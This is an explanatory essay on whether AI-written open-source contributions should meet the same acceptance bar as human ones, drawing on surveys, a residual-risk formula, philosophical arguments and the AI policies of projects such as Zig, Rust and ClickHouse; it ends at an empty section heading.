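# Should AI contributors face the same acceptance bar as human contributors or a higher one?

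## How a contribution gets accepted

Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, change and share. Many open-source projects grow partly through contributions, which are changes offered by outsiders, such as bug fixes, new features or corrections to documentation. A maintainer is a person with the authority to accept or refuse these changes. The acceptance bar is the full set of requirements a contribution must meet: the quality of the result, evidence that it works, and conditions on whoever submits it, such as a signed legal agreement.

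AI models now write a large and growing share of these contributions, in whole or in part, and projects disagree about how to handle them. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, examined the policies of 67 prominent projects. Some ban AI-written work, some allow it with disclosure and a person who answers for it, and others restate their existing quality rules. To judge between these policies, it helps to know what standard projects applied when only people contributed.

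### One bug fix, from report to release

CPython, the standard implementation of the Python programming language, publishes a detailed guide for contributors. In an invented example, a user finds that a CPython function for reading dates crashes on 29 February. She opens an issue, which is a public report of the problem. Python's quick reference for contributors asks for an issue before any change except trivial ones such as typo fixes.

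She decides to fix the bug herself. Following Python's *Lifecycle of a pull request*, she starts a branch (a separate line of work) from the project's main version, edits the code, runs the tests on her own machine and pushes the result to her fork, a personal copy of the project. Then she opens a pull request (PR), a proposed change submitted to the repository for review. She puts the issue number in its title and adds a short news entry about the change. So far, she has done nearly all the work.

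As a first-time contributor, she must also sign an agreement that settles the rights to her code, and a bot checks that she has signed it, according to Python's *Accepting pull requests*. Many other projects instead ask for a sign-off, a formal statement that the submitter has the right to contribute the work, usually under a short text called the Developer Certificate of Origin.

Next, a continuous integration (CI) service automatically builds the software with the proposed change and runs its tests. *Uncovering the Benefits and Challenges of Continuous Integration Practices* (2021), a study of three organisations, describes four points at which tests can run: on the developer's machine, on the PR, on the main version after the merge, and before a release. The project or its host pays for the machines. Passing these tests is limited evidence that a change works, because it only means that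 no existing test failed. If nobody had written a test for leap days, the tests would also have passed with the bug present.

A maintainer reads the change to judge whether it fixes the cause or hides the symptom, and whether it would alter a result that other programs rely on. This step takes the most work, and someone other than the author has to do it. Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, measured this work in PRs from 2025 that people had submitted without a detected agent. When the submitter had no earlier code in the project, a merged PR drew on average about three comments and five and a half reviews, and took 3.7 days. PRs from the same group that were closed without being merged drew about as much attention and stayed open for almost 19 days.

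In the example, the maintainer asks for one more test, for the year 2100, which is divisible by four but is not a leap year. The contributor adds it, CI runs again, and the maintainer rereads the PR. Such rounds are common. *Work Practices and Challenges in Pull-Based Development*, by Gousios, Zaidman and colleagues, reports a spring 2014 survey of 749 maintainers. About half said they often or always asked for more work after a discussion. Only 9% often or always closed a PR quickly when its author stopped responding, so most were prepared to wait.

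The maintainer then merges the change, accepting it into the project. She may also label it for backporting, which means copying it into older versions that still receive support. Once the change is merged, the project's maintainers have to keep the code working. If it fails a year later, the contributor may help but isn't obliged to, and the maintainers can't abandon it as easily. They also bear the residual risk, which is the probability that a contribution still has a serious defect after passing review.

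Code review also spreads knowledge and awareness within a team. Gousios and colleagues cite earlier research by Bacchelli and Bird, who found that this benefit outweighed the defects that review caught. A maintainer who spends an hour reviewing a leap-day fix may be training someone who will later review similar fixes.

### What maintainers weighed before AI

Maintainers told Gousios and colleagues that they cared most about correctness and code quality, and they looked for tests as evidence of both. Acceptance decisions support this. *Pull Request Decision Explained* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) analysed 3.35 million PRs from 11,230 projects, all submitted by mid-2019, before today's AI tools existed. In projects with CI, the percentage of failed builds alone accounted for 18% of the variation in acceptance that the study's statistical model explained.

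Maintainers could still reject correct code because it didn't suit the project. A leap-day fix may work but add a large outside library that they don't want to maintain. *A Preliminary Analysis on the Effects of Propensity to Trust* (2017) summarizes earlier research in which only about 13% of contributions closed without merging were closed for purely technical reasons. The size of the change and the amount of discussion about it also mattered.

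The contributor's record also mattered. A maintainer cannot check everything, and if someone's last ten fixes held up, that is some reason to expect the eleventh will too. Zhang and colleagues found that a PR was more likely to be accepted if its contributor had submitted more PRs before, and much less likely the longer it stayed open. They attribute the effect of time partly to contributors who stop answering. This is plausible, but hard or contentious changes also stay open longer.

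Effort is harder to document, because no checklist covers it. A clear description, a test and a sensible commit history used to take time, and someone who had spent that time had probably also tried the fix, so maintainers could treat them as a rough sign of care they couldn't see. Coding agents weaken that inference. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a PR in which the tool wrote both the code and a structured description of its purpose and scope. Such a description takes the submitter almost no effort, so it is now weak evidence that anyone tried the change. Yang and colleagues quote a maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib as saying that AI "changes the cost balance between generating and reviewing code".

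Human contributors were not all treated equally, though the research is mixed on how large the difference was. The 2017 summary cites studies in which outsiders and core developers fared alike, and another in which people known to the core team did better. Zhang and colleagues help explain the conflict. Across all the PRs they studied, core members had better odds of acceptance and first-time submitters had worse odds. But submitters closed their own PRs in 43.6% of cases, and most of those submitters were core members. Among PRs that somebody else decided, both differences nearly disappeared, while the effect of a longer record remained.

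Gao and colleagues found a gap in 2025 as well. Projects merged 89.7% of human PRs from the people who owned the most code and 78.4% of those from people who owned none. The comparison includes PRs that owners merged themselves, so it probably overstates how differently reviewers treated the two groups. Even so, newcomers had to sign an agreement that regulars had signed years earlier, they needed someone else to merge their PRs, and their PRs took a day or so longer. Projects could believe they held all code to one standard and still want more reassurance from a stranger.

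### Five kinds of AI involvement

"AI-written" covers arrangements that have little in common for a reviewer. Autocomplete, the oldest, proposes the next few words or lines while a person types. A coding agent takes a task description, edits files, runs tests, and can open the PR itself. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites earlier work that distinguishes software that humans write with an agent's help from software that agents write and humans review.

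| Kind | Who writes the change | Who checks it before submission | What the maintainer can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | A person, with suggestions | The same person, while typing | Usually nothing |
| AI-assisted contribution | A model, partly or wholly | A person who takes responsibility for it | Whatever that person discloses |
| Silent agent PR | An agent, at least in part | Unknown | An ordinary account and PR; traces of the agent only in the commits |
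| Disclosed agent PR | An agent, at least in part | Unknown | An agent's account, or a mark in the title, description or other PR metadata |
| Autonomous agent | An agent, which also chooses the task | No person checks each change | Depends on the account it uses |

The rows overlap because they vary in both how much a person did and how much of that the maintainer can see. An expert who read every line of an agent's PR may or may not disclose the agent's role, and an undisclosed agent PR may also come from somebody who never opened the file.

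The account name is a poor guide to whether an AI agent wrote a contribution. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) notes that GitHub Copilot's agent and Devin work through their own bot accounts, whereas Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open PRs from the account of the developer who launched them. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), Khosravani and Mockus searched for traces of agents in commits, the individual saved changes that make up a PR. In data up to October 2025, they found 850,157 commits by Claude Code. Searching for its bot account alone found only 3.3% of them. Most of the others were identifiable from a line in the commit message, such as one naming Claude as co-author. Some tools, which Khosravani and Mockus call "silent", leave no trace in the commits, only a configuration file in the project.

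Gao and colleagues label PRs with a known agent "AI-only" or "Human+AI" depending on whether the account looks like a bot. A PR that Claude Code wrote and opened from a developer's account therefore counts as joint work even if the developer never read it. Comparisons based on these labels reflect the type of account at least as much as the amount of human effort.

The same differences complicate rules for AI contributions. A duty to disclose any use of AI would cover autocomplete. In a 2023 GitHub survey that Khosravani and Mockus cite, 92% of developers reported using AI coding tools, and a label that nearly everyone must attach gives reviewers no useful information. A ban on bot accounts would stop Copilot's agent but not Claude Code. Requiring the submitter to understand every line makes sense for AI-assisted work, but with an autonomous agent there is no person to meet the requirement,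 so the rule either becomes a ban or needs some substitute for that person. Extra scrutiny for PRs marked as an agent's work falls only on those who disclose it.

### How much of the work is now AI's

Agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of the PRs opened on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), which draws on GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026). That came to 110 million PRs, about six times the March number. *Octoverse* totals generally include private repositories, where companies review their own staff's work, so the figure does not describe the PRs that volunteer maintainers receive.

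Rojas (2026) explains in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that GitHub adds a PR to this total when it can detect that an agent drafted it, and regards the result as a minimum. Because GitHub counts PRs and not lines, the total does not measure how much code AI writes. Agent-started pull requests were somewhat more likely than the rest to touch several files (87% against 79%), which may give reviewers more to check.

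Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026) counts only public PRs that carry an agent's mark, and put them at 21% of its sample at the end of October 2026. The two figures are compatible because Amplifying leaves out private projects and undeclared agents. Some of its counts are estimates.

Much of the detailed research on agent PRs uses data from 2025, when agents were weaker and had fewer users. The sample in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* ends in July 2025, and the PRs that Watanabe and colleagues studied date from the ten weeks after Claude Code's release that February. EconoTimes reports that agent activity picked up around June 2026, as models and tools improved.

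The signals that reviewers used to rely on also no longer agree. Yang and colleagues recount how a member of the technical steering committee of Node.js, a widely used platform for running JavaScript, submitted a PR of 19,000 lines that Claude Code had generated. More than 80 developers signed a petition for a project-wide ban on AI-assisted contributions. By the standards of 2019, the submitter had the best possible record, but the petitioners objected to the PR's size and origin. A reviewer could have refused 19,000 lines from anyone, because nobody can review that much code properly. The petitioners wanted a rule that would also cover a ten-line leap-day fix with a good test and a careful person behind it, if a model had generated it.

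## What it means to hold AI and human work to the same bar

Many projects promise to hold AI-written work to the same bar as everything else. That promise can mean at least four different things.

Parity of quality means the finished change has to be equally good whoever wrote it. For example, a fix for a leap-day bug must return the right date, suit the project and break nothing else. Parity of evidence means every submitter has to supply the same proof, such as a test that fails without the fix and passes with it. Parity of depth means the reviewer reads each change equally closely. Parity of access means each submission has the same claim on a reviewer's time, with no separate queue, limit or ban.

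Under the OpenInfra Foundation's *AI Policy*, AI-assisted work must meet the usual standards of quality, correctness, security and licensing, and "neither a higher nor a lower bar applies because a tool was involved". This makes the quality standard equal but doesn't specify how long reviewers should spend checking the work. The *AI Policy* of Home Assistant, a home-automation project, also sets one high bar for all contributions. It doesn't give autonomous agents equal access, though, because maintainers close any PR they believe one created, even if the patch is flawless.

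Individual reviewers are more likely to demand extra evidence for AI-written PRs than to review them last. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 people in 31 countries who had code review experience. Only 19.2% said they apply the same entry criteria whoever the author is. Two thirds want an AI-written PR to pass its tests before they start reading, and 41.8% want evidence that a known person will maintain the code, but only 13.4% review AI-written PRs last. Respondents chose from a prepared list of stricter criteria, which may have led some to pick one. A third would demand higher quality from newcomers they suspect of submitting one-off AI-assisted PRs than from established contributors.

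These kinds of parity can conflict. Suppose a maintainer has ten hours a week for review, and ten PRs arrive that need an hour each. If AI tools double the number to twenty, she can give each PR half an hour, which keeps access equal but makes every review shallower. Or she can keep to an hour each and choose ten PRs to turn away. Equal access could also mean either equal time for each PR or equal time for each contributor. If it means equal time for each PR, a contributor whose agent opens ten a week gets ten times as much of her attention as someone who writes one by hand.

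The same kind of test can also be weaker evidence when it comes from a model. A person who adds a test for the year 2100 has probably thought about the leap-year rule. A model can write a test that only repeats the code's logic, and so passes whether or not that logic is right. People write such tests too, but not by the hundred. One reviewer told Rahman and colleagues about switching from skimming new tests to reading them with "maximum scrutiny".

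### Residual risk

Whether equal review produces equal quality depends on two numbers. Let p be the probability that a contribution has a serious defect before review, and d the probability that review detects such a defect if there is one. Assume for now that reviewers refuse no good work. Of all contributions, a share p(1 − d) is defective and gets through, and a share 1 − p is sound and gets through. The residual risk is the defective part of everything that gets through:

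residual risk = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose people submit 1,000 contributions to a hypothetical project, where 10% of contributions have a serious defect (p) and reviewers catch 70% of those (d). Reviewers then catch 70 of the 100 defective contributions and merge the other 30 along with the 900 sound ones, so 3.2% of the 930 merged contributions have a serious defect.

| Case | p | d | Defective changes merged per 1,000 submitted | Residual risk |
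|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human work | 10% | 70% | 30 | 3.2% |
| More defects, same review | 15% | 70% | 45 | 5.0% |
| More defects, closer review | 15% | 81% | 28 | 3.2% |
| As many defects, harder to see | 10% | 50% | 50 | 5.3% |
| Fewer defects, lighter review | 5% | 37% | 32 | 3.2% |

If AI-written work had a serious defect 15% of the time, the same review would leave a residual risk of 5.0%, so reviewing AI and human work to the same depth would not produce the same quality. Reviewers would have to catch 81% of defects to bring the risk back to 3.2%. This may be harder than it sounds, because the extra defects are ones they currently miss.

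AI-written work could also be defective as often as human work but have defects that are harder to see. If the detection rate d fell to 50%, the residual risk would be 5.3%, slightly higher than in the case with more defects. A study that only counted defects at submission would miss this problem.

Anyone who uses the formula to justify stricter review of weak AI agents also has to accept lighter review of strong ones. If a model's work had serious defects only 5% of the time, reviewers could catch just 37% of them and the defect rate after review would still be 3.2%.

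The odds that a merged change is defective equal the odds before review multiplied by 1 − d, where d is the share of defective changes that review catches. Information about where a change came from therefore matters to the extent that review misses defects. The risk stays at p, the probability of a defect before review, if review catches nothing, and falls to zero regardless of origin if review catches everything.

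Criminal courts face a similar conflict. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) cites research on decisions about whom to detain as a danger to the public. A single risk threshold serves public safety best, but common definitions of fairness require a different threshold for each racial group. This holds whether a person or a program applies the rule. In code review, if p or d differs between human and AI work, a maintainer can generally equalise the depth of review or the residual risk, but not both.

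The numbers in the table are invented. Real ones are hard to get because nobody can count the defects that both reviewers and users have missed.

### The case for parity

The Linux Foundation's *Guidance Regarding Use of Generative AI Tools for Open Source Software Development* states the parity view. The foundation, which hosts Linux and many other projects, argues that open source has thrived because peers review each contribution on its technical merits. It concludes that code from AI tools "should be treated no differently".

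The foundation adds two checks. Contributors should make sure that the AI tool's terms of use don't conflict with the project's licence. If the output contains someone else's copyrighted material, they should also confirm that they have permission to use it and give attribution. Only the first check is specific to AI, since people can copy code too. Individual projects may also set their own rules, including whether to accept AI contributions. The foundation therefore supports the same quality standard and review for AI and human work, but asks for slightly more evidence about rights when AI is used.

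Holding AI and human work to the same bar follows the old principle of judging the work and not its author. The principle strongly supports parity of quality. A wrong date does the same damage whoever wrote the function, and nothing in the formula supports tolerating a higher residual risk from one source than from another. The principle gives weaker support to parity of depth, because review doesn't reveal every defect. With d at 70%, a maintainer merges three in ten of the defective changes she receives, and her only protection against those is a low p, which maintainers have always estimated partly from the author's record.

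Defenders of parity also point out that people make the same mistakes. In *Stop Judging AI Using Standards You Don't Apply to Humans*, Miessler (2025) answers the complaint that AI output varies from one run to the next by arguing that a hundred security experts would also give massively different answers if asked how to do a security assessment. This kind of argument bears mostly on d in the formula, because if the errors are alike, which would have to be measured, a reviewer who can spot one can spot the other. It doesn't settle p, because two authors can make the same kinds of mistake at very different rates.

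Another objection is practical: to apply a stricter bar to AI, maintainers need some way to tell which work is AI's. Silent agent PRs have no label in their title or description. If a label brings closer scrutiny, contributors also have a reason to leave it off. Maintainers then review some work with a p of 15% as if p were 10%, which raises the residual risk among the PRs reviewed that way.

Some projects require disclosure anyway. Kyverno, a tool for enforcing rules on cloud systems, asks contributors to disclose meaningful AI use and regards this as "trust infrastructure", according to CNCF's *Sustaining open source in the age of generative AI* (2026). Disclosure probably works best when contributors lose little by being honest. The difficulty of detecting AI use is a problem for any rule that depends on labeling work as AI-made, whether the rule concerns evidence, depth of review or access.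 It doesn't affect a shared quality standard, because that applies to all work regardless of label.

Treating all AI-assisted contributions as average is unfair to careful contributors and lets too many defects through from careless ones. Suppose half of these contributions come from people who check them carefully, with a p of 5%, and half from people who don't, with a p of 25%. The average p is 15%, so a maintainer who goes by the average reviews everything at a d of 81%. The residual risk is then 1.0% for the careful group and 5.9% for the careless one. To reach 3.2% in both, she would need a d of 37% for the careful group and 90% for the careless one.

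A sign that separates these groups is therefore more useful than the AI label. Rahman and colleagues asked what makes an AI-written pull request from a newcomer credible. Of the respondents, 82.4% rated a professional response to initial feedback as highly or extremely influential, and 81.2% said the same of testing evidence beyond "it works for me." Only 23.4% rated an active GitHub profile that highly. A project can ask every contributor for test evidence and a reply to feedback, so it can use these signs without separate rules for AI.

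Strictness can also make a project lose good work, which the formula has ignored so far. Suppose the invented project starts requiring a long written account of how each change was made. A fifth of the contributors with sound changes give up, and reviewers catch no more defects than before. Of 1,000 contributions, the project now merges 30 defective ones and 720 sound ones. It loses 180 sound changes, and its residual risk rises from 3.2% to 4.0%. A new requirement lowers the residual risk only if it removes a larger share of the defective changes than of the sound ones.

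### The case for strictness

Robles and German (2026), in *You can contribute if you*, studied the AI policies of 209 projects. They describe review as an investment under uncertainty, because a maintainer must decide whether to spend time on a change before she knows what it is worth. Visible effort used to help her decide. It suggested that a contributor had taken care, and that a newcomer was worth teaching even if the patch was poor. AI weakens both signals, since a model can now write even the replies to review comments.

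Knowing less about a submitter makes p more uncertain, but does not by itself make it higher. A separate reason to expect a higher p is that models can finish many weak patches that their authors would once have abandoned before they reached a maintainer. If this is the problem, the natural remedy is to ask for evidence that is harder to fake, so this argument concerns parity of evidence. The loss of the signal about newcomers concerns access. A maintainer who spends an hour on a poor patch partly to train a future colleague achieves much less if the submitter forwards her comments to a model. The formula omits this training benefit.

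Another argument for a stricter bar is that AI's errors are harder to see. Of the 42 projects in the sample that prohibit AI contributions, 33 gave code quality as a reason, and Robles and German summarise these projects' complaint as code that is subtly wrong but passes superficial review. This claim about d reflects maintainers' experience and is not a measurement.

*Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) raises a similar worry about software for quantum computers, where generated claims may depend on subtle mathematical assumptions that take a lot of effort to check. It still recommends applying the same requirements to all contributions and running the necessary checks automatically before a maintainer reviews them. This raises d for everyone, and projects don't have to detect AI use. However, someone who fixes a small bug by hand has to meet requirements that a project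 may have introduced because of AI.

How much a reviewer can check also depends on the kind of change. Of the 209 projects, only DuckDB, a database project, had a policy that explicitly separates bug fixes from new features. In Robles and German's explanation of the policy, a reviewer can verify a bug fix against a known right answer, while a feature requires judgement about design.

Rahman and colleagues found a related pattern when they asked reviewers how likely they were to accept a change that had passed its tests without requesting further explanation. For a refactor, which reorganises code and should not change what it does, 52.3% were likely or very likely to accept a person's version and 19.7% an AI's. This gap was the largest among eight kinds of change. It makes sense in terms of d, because existing tests may not reveal that a refactor has changed some behaviour. However, the survey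 always asked about human work first, and its question about AI work put more emphasis on the need for human explanation, so the 33-point gap is an upper bound on the effect of authorship.

The formula gives the risk per merged change, so it leaves out the volume of AI contributions, which matters in two ways. Twice as many contributions at the same residual risk put twice as many defects into the software. If reviewers' hours stay fixed, more contributions also mean less attention for each one. Suppose submissions to the invented project double to 2,000, p stays at 10%, and d falls from 70% to 50% because reviewers are rushed. The project then merges 100 defective changes instead of 30, even though the AI's work is no worse than the human work. The residual risk rises to 5.3% for both human and AI contributions.

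In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 77.8% of respondents reported more PRs to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. This is a good reason to limit access, but not necessarily for AI alone. A cap on how many PRs one person may have open at once would protect reviewers from being overloaded, whether or not the PRs were written with AI, and would still let someone submit one careful AI-assisted fix.

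Finally, a model bears no consequences when its code fails. A person who submits careless work risks their reputation and sometimes their job, so they have a reason to check it first, which lowers p. They may also come back to repair the damage, which the formula leaves out. But a person who submits an AI-assisted contribution has the same reasons to be careful, so the argument applies mainly to autonomous agents and to people with nothing to lose, such as those using throwaway accounts. It can support requiring extra evidence from them or restricting their access.

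### The dispute over double standards

Before coding agents existed, philosophers argued about whether machines should meet a higher standard than people. Their dispute is about transparency, or how well a decision-maker can explain a decision such as whether to grant bail, parole or a loan.

Zerilli and colleagues argue that critics of opaque software overestimate how transparent people are. A loan officer may base a decision on an applicant's clothes, and a judge may settle on a fair outcome and then search for precedents that support it. People often construct their reasons afterwards, and others usually accept them. They conclude that software should give similar kinds of reasons, such as which factors counted and how much, but need not expose its inner workings. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues similarly argue that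 people wrongly believe they understand how others decide.

On this view, a double standard has drawbacks. Zerilli and colleagues criticise a committee of the UK House of Lords for being willing to delay AI systems that substantially affect people's lives if those systems could not fully explain their decisions. Such delays could keep better tools out of medicine and law. They argue that standards "ought to be sensitive to the stakes of a decision", whether a person or an AI makes it.

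They use this principle against two arguments that also come up in code review. The first is that a single algorithm can affect millions of people. They reply that a supreme court can too, and that both should meet a higher standard when the stakes are higher. The second is that machines face no punishment. They reply that penalties exist because human motives lead people to do wrong, so a machine without such motives doesn't need them. This second reply seems less convincing for code, because fear of embarrassment also makes well-meaning people check for mistakes, and models make mistakes too.

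Zerilli and colleagues allow one exception, which is if AI became much more accurate and less biased than people. A stricter standard would then probably be justified, because there would be little reason to use AI if it did no better. In code review, a project could demand a lower residual risk from a very good agent. It might still review that agent's work more lightly than a person's if p were low enough.

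*Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2021) gives two arguments for holding algorithms to a higher standard than people. The first uses the Boeing 737 Max that crashed on Lion Air Flight 610, killing 189 people. To prevent another crash, engineers needed to know that the plane's design relied heavily on one sensor, which had failed. An explanation in terms of reasons, such as that the control software "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down, would have been useless for that purpose. The second argument is that people can inspect and change an algorithm's design far more easily than a brain's, so they are more responsible for it and should, by default, demand more of it.

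Günther and Kasirzadeh's other argument is about systems that can't be explained in terms of reasons. A network that recognises dogs may rely on an arithmetic combination of pixel values that matches no belief anyone could put into words. A simplified explanation may misrepresent what the network computes, and nobody can check whether it does. They conclude that only an explanation of the design is adequate for these systems. They agree with Zerilli and colleagues about algorithms whose reasons people can identify, and they accept that other considerations, such as the loss of a powerful tool, can override the default.

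Neither argument fully applies to pull requests. A maintainer can read the submitted code line by line, even if the process that produced it is opaque. People designed the flawed Boeing system, so the crash is as much a reason to inspect human work closely as AI work. Maintainers also don't design the models that contributors use, so the argument from responsibility applies less to them. Opacity matters in review mainly when a maintainer needs to know something the code doesn't show, such as which alternatives the author considered and why they left something out.

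Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, accepts that people often invent reasons for their actions afterwards, but argues that stating a reason also commits them to it. A contributor who says "I kept the old date format because other programs rely on it" will probably try to keep it in the next patch too, so the stated reason helps a maintainer predict what they will do. The explanation tools Peters discusses don't have this effect, because they infer another system's reasons from outside and don't change how it behaves. This doesn't settle whether a coding agent sticks to its stated reasons, which a maintainer can partly test over several rounds of review.

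Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that people may be no more transparent than machines, but argues that they are opaque in a different way. The hidden processes behind human decisions are fairly uniform and change slowly, while AI systems differ from each other and change fast. So a stricter demand on AI isn't a double standard, because people and AI are both judged on how stable, uniform and safe their hidden processes are.

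Of the philosophical arguments, this one probably bears most directly on review. An experienced maintainer knows roughly how often people get dates wrong and where to look. But her impression of coding agents may come from a model that has since been replaced, so her estimates of both p and d may be out of date. That supports caution with unfamiliar tools, but if agents have improved since she formed her view, she will be too strict.

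*Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) recommends against uses of AI that leave people only to check its outputs, on the grounds that the ability to explain decisions is what ultimately matters. A maintainer who spends her days reviewing agents' PRs is in a somewhat similar position, but she still decides what to merge and can explain that decision herself.

Reviewers already tend to apply stricter standards when the stakes are higher. Among the respondents to Rahman and colleagues, 86.2% were likely to accept a person's low-risk clean-up without further explanation, but only 8.4% were likely to do so for a person's security-sensitive code. For AI-written changes, the figures were 73.6% and 5.4%, so the kind of change mattered far more than whether a person or an AI wrote it.

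## The rules open-source projects have written

Few popular open-source projects have a written rule about AI. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) covers the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories that met a few activity criteria, including at least one commit in 2026. Hora and Robbes searched the contribution guidelines for terms such as "LLM" (large language model), looked for separate AI policy files, and read what they found. Only 118 projects had a policy. The other 882 presumably judge AI-written work by their ordinary rules, though this search would miss a policy on a wiki or mailing list.

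Of the 118 projects, 60 welcome AI help, 32 permit it without encouraging it, and 26 (22%) discourage it. Some 51% require disclosure, and 74% require human involvement. Some of the categories are loose. Hora and Robbes count the app framework Electron among projects that require disclosure, although Electron only encourages it. Their group of projects that discourage AI help includes both Mastodon, which does "not encourage" AI-assisted contributions, and PostgREST, which expressly forbids them, so at most 22% of the sample bans them outright.

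Yang and colleagues studied how projects reason about AI by looking at projects that had rules about it. They found 37 among the 800 most-starred repositories and 30 more by following links from those 37. They sorted the 67 cases by the main reasoning behind each policy, as it stood in February 2026.

| Group | Cases | Main reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibitionist | 14 (21%) | Some AI output carries risks that review can't remove, so it shouldn't reach review |
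| Boundary-and-accountability | 40 (60%) | AI-written work is acceptable under conditions such as disclosure, a responsible person and proof that it works |
| Quality-first | 13 (19%) | Existing rules on quality and reviewers' time are enough |

These percentages describe a collection of projects with rules, not open source as a whole. The groups also overlap, because in 23 cases the researchers saw a second line of reasoning beside the main one. They disagreed most often about whether a project was quality-first or boundary-and-accountability, and settled those cases by asking whether the project had set a condition that applies only to AI.

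They also identified 12 strategies in four families: controlling what may enter, restoring responsibility and evidence, protecting reviewers' time, and changing the platform or the incentives. Even in the boundary-and-accountability group, 43% of projects ban some kind of AI submission, such as PRs that a model generated entirely. That is about 17 projects, more than the whole prohibitionist group.

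*The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source* (2026), a running list kept by the analyst firm RedMonk, began with 32 organisations and grew as readers suggested others. Its compiler says it is certainly incomplete. At the latest count, it covered 86 or 87 organisations (RedMonk gives both figures) and 72 formal policies, most of which permit AI help. The first bans were mostly in operating systems and security-critical software. Bans have since spread to game engines and desktop programs such as the image editor GIMP, so the type of software no longer predicts a ban very well.

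About a fifth of the projects with a policy are against AI contributions in each of three samples, collected by Hora and Robbes, Yang and colleagues, and Robles and German. In Robles and German's sample, 42 of 209 projects prohibit them. The agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because the samples probably overlap and each team used different criteria to decide which projects were against AI contributions.

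### Bans

The Zig programming language has one of the broadest bans on AI use. Under its *Code of Conduct*, as of July 2026, contributors may not submit code or prose from a language model or paraphrase its output. They also may not use one to correct spelling, translate, brainstorm or find bugs. A correct leap-day fix would break the rules if its author had asked a chatbot where the bug was.

Part of the reason is a shortage of reviewers. *Zig's Anti-AI Contribution Policy* quotes Zig's rationale, which starts from the fact that successful projects eventually receive more PRs than they can process. Yang and colleagues report that Zig's maintainers also blamed GitHub, complaining that one of its features turned a user's simple bug description into a long monologue with false information added. The maintainers expected fewer violations when Zig moved to another host, Codeberg.

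The NetBSD operating system project presumes that code from a language model is "tainted", and its developers may not commit any without written approval from the core team. The concern is copyright, so the rule applies regardless of the code's quality.

Other bans are narrower. On 11 November 2026, the directory Open Source Says No listed 22 projects that refuse AI-written work. One is the photo manager immich, whose maintainers explain that LLM-generated pull requests tend to need a lot of back-and-forth. Another is the search engine Meilisearch, which won't consider AI-generated code, tests or comments in "external contributions". As worded, this rule doesn't apply to Meilisearch's own developers. It sets a higher bar only for outside contributors who use AI, which makes some sense if the maintainers' main worry is that they can't tell how carefully a stranger has checked the output.

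### Conditions

Ghostty, a terminal program, accepts AI-assisted contributions if the submitter names the tool and describes how much of the work it did. The submitter must also understand all of the code and be able to explain it without AI. That explanation is extra evidence about the submitter, and requiring it rules out autonomous agents because there would be no person to give it.

Five teams of the Rust programming language adopted a policy for its main repository in the summer of 2026. Nelson (2026), who drafted the policy, gives three reasons for it in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*. Polished work no longer shows that its author made an effort or understood it, easier coding worsens an existing shortage of reviewers, and people who paste messages to and from a model waste everyone's time. Before the policy, moderators had set up dedicated channels to deal with such cases,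 which Nelson thought made the project less open and welcoming. The three reasons concern evidence of effort and understanding, and reviewers' time, not whether AI's code is worse. A project can address both concerns without a ban.

Some projects respond to AI by asking more of everyone. Kornia, a computer vision library, requires the log of a local test run with every PR that changes how the software works. Yang and colleagues found this rule in Kornia's AI policy, but it also applies to people who write code by hand. Everyone has to provide the same evidence, which makes a little extra work for careful contributors who never caused the problem.

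The OpenInfra Foundation's policy, last revised in September 2026, sets the same bar for AI-assisted work as for any other. Reviewers must not reject a change because it carries an AI label, but they should check that a labelled change comes with enough explanation of its context and purpose. The foundation refuses purely autonomous submissions with no identifiable person behind them, because nobody would maintain the work. It exempts well-documented automated processes, such as release tools, if a person or team takes responsibility for them. By Yang and colleagues' test, this is a boundary-and-accountability policy because the labelling and extra explanation apply only to AI, even though the standard for the code is the same.

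### Ordinary quality rules

ClickHouse, a database project, tells contributors that they don't have to disclose AI use, comparing AI to a code editor or a keyboard. Only four of the 118 policies that Hora and Robbes studied explicitly waive disclosure.

ClickHouse comes closest to holding AI and human contributors to the same bar. Its reviewers often won't know whether AI wrote a change, so they can't read AI-written work more closely. If AI-written changes do contain more defects, or defects that are harder to spot, the ones ClickHouse merges will be riskier than the human-written ones. It has to rely on tests and careful review of every change.

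The developers of uv, a tool for installing Python packages, also support using AI and say they hold a high bar for all contributions. But they require a person to understand what the AI produced, and they don't allow autonomous agents. An agent's correct leap-day fix could therefore meet the same quality bar as a person's and still be unacceptable until someone has read and understood it.

The name of a project's group is a poor guide to its actual rules. Yang and colleagues quote Oh My Zsh, which manages settings for a command-line program, as a clear case of quality-first thinking because its maintainers say they care about accountability and don't want to police tools. But Hora and Robbes quote the same project asking contributors to mention meaningful AI use.

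| Project | Quality | Evidence | Depth of review | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zig | Does not arise | Does not arise | Does not arise | Closed to AI-written work |
| Meilisearch | Does not arise for outsiders | Does not arise for outsiders | Does not arise for outsiders | Closed to outsiders' AI-written work |
| Ghostty | No separate standard | More for AI | Left to reviewers | Open if a person can explain the change |
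| OpenInfra | Same | More for AI | Left to reviewers | Open if a person is accountable |
| ClickHouse | Same | Same | Same in practice, if reviewers don't know the origin | Open |
| uv | Same | More for AI | Left to reviewers | Closed to autonomous agents |

Projects are vaguest about whether AI contributions get the same depth of review as human ones. An exception is Spec Kit, a GitHub project for planning software that AI will write. It welcomes AI help but requires contributors to disclose it, explaining that without disclosure maintainers find it harder to decide how much scrutiny to apply. So Spec Kit openly plans to review some contributions more closely than others. Most projects that ask for disclosure probably intend the same thing, since reviewers have little other use for the information.

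### Rules that changed in 2026

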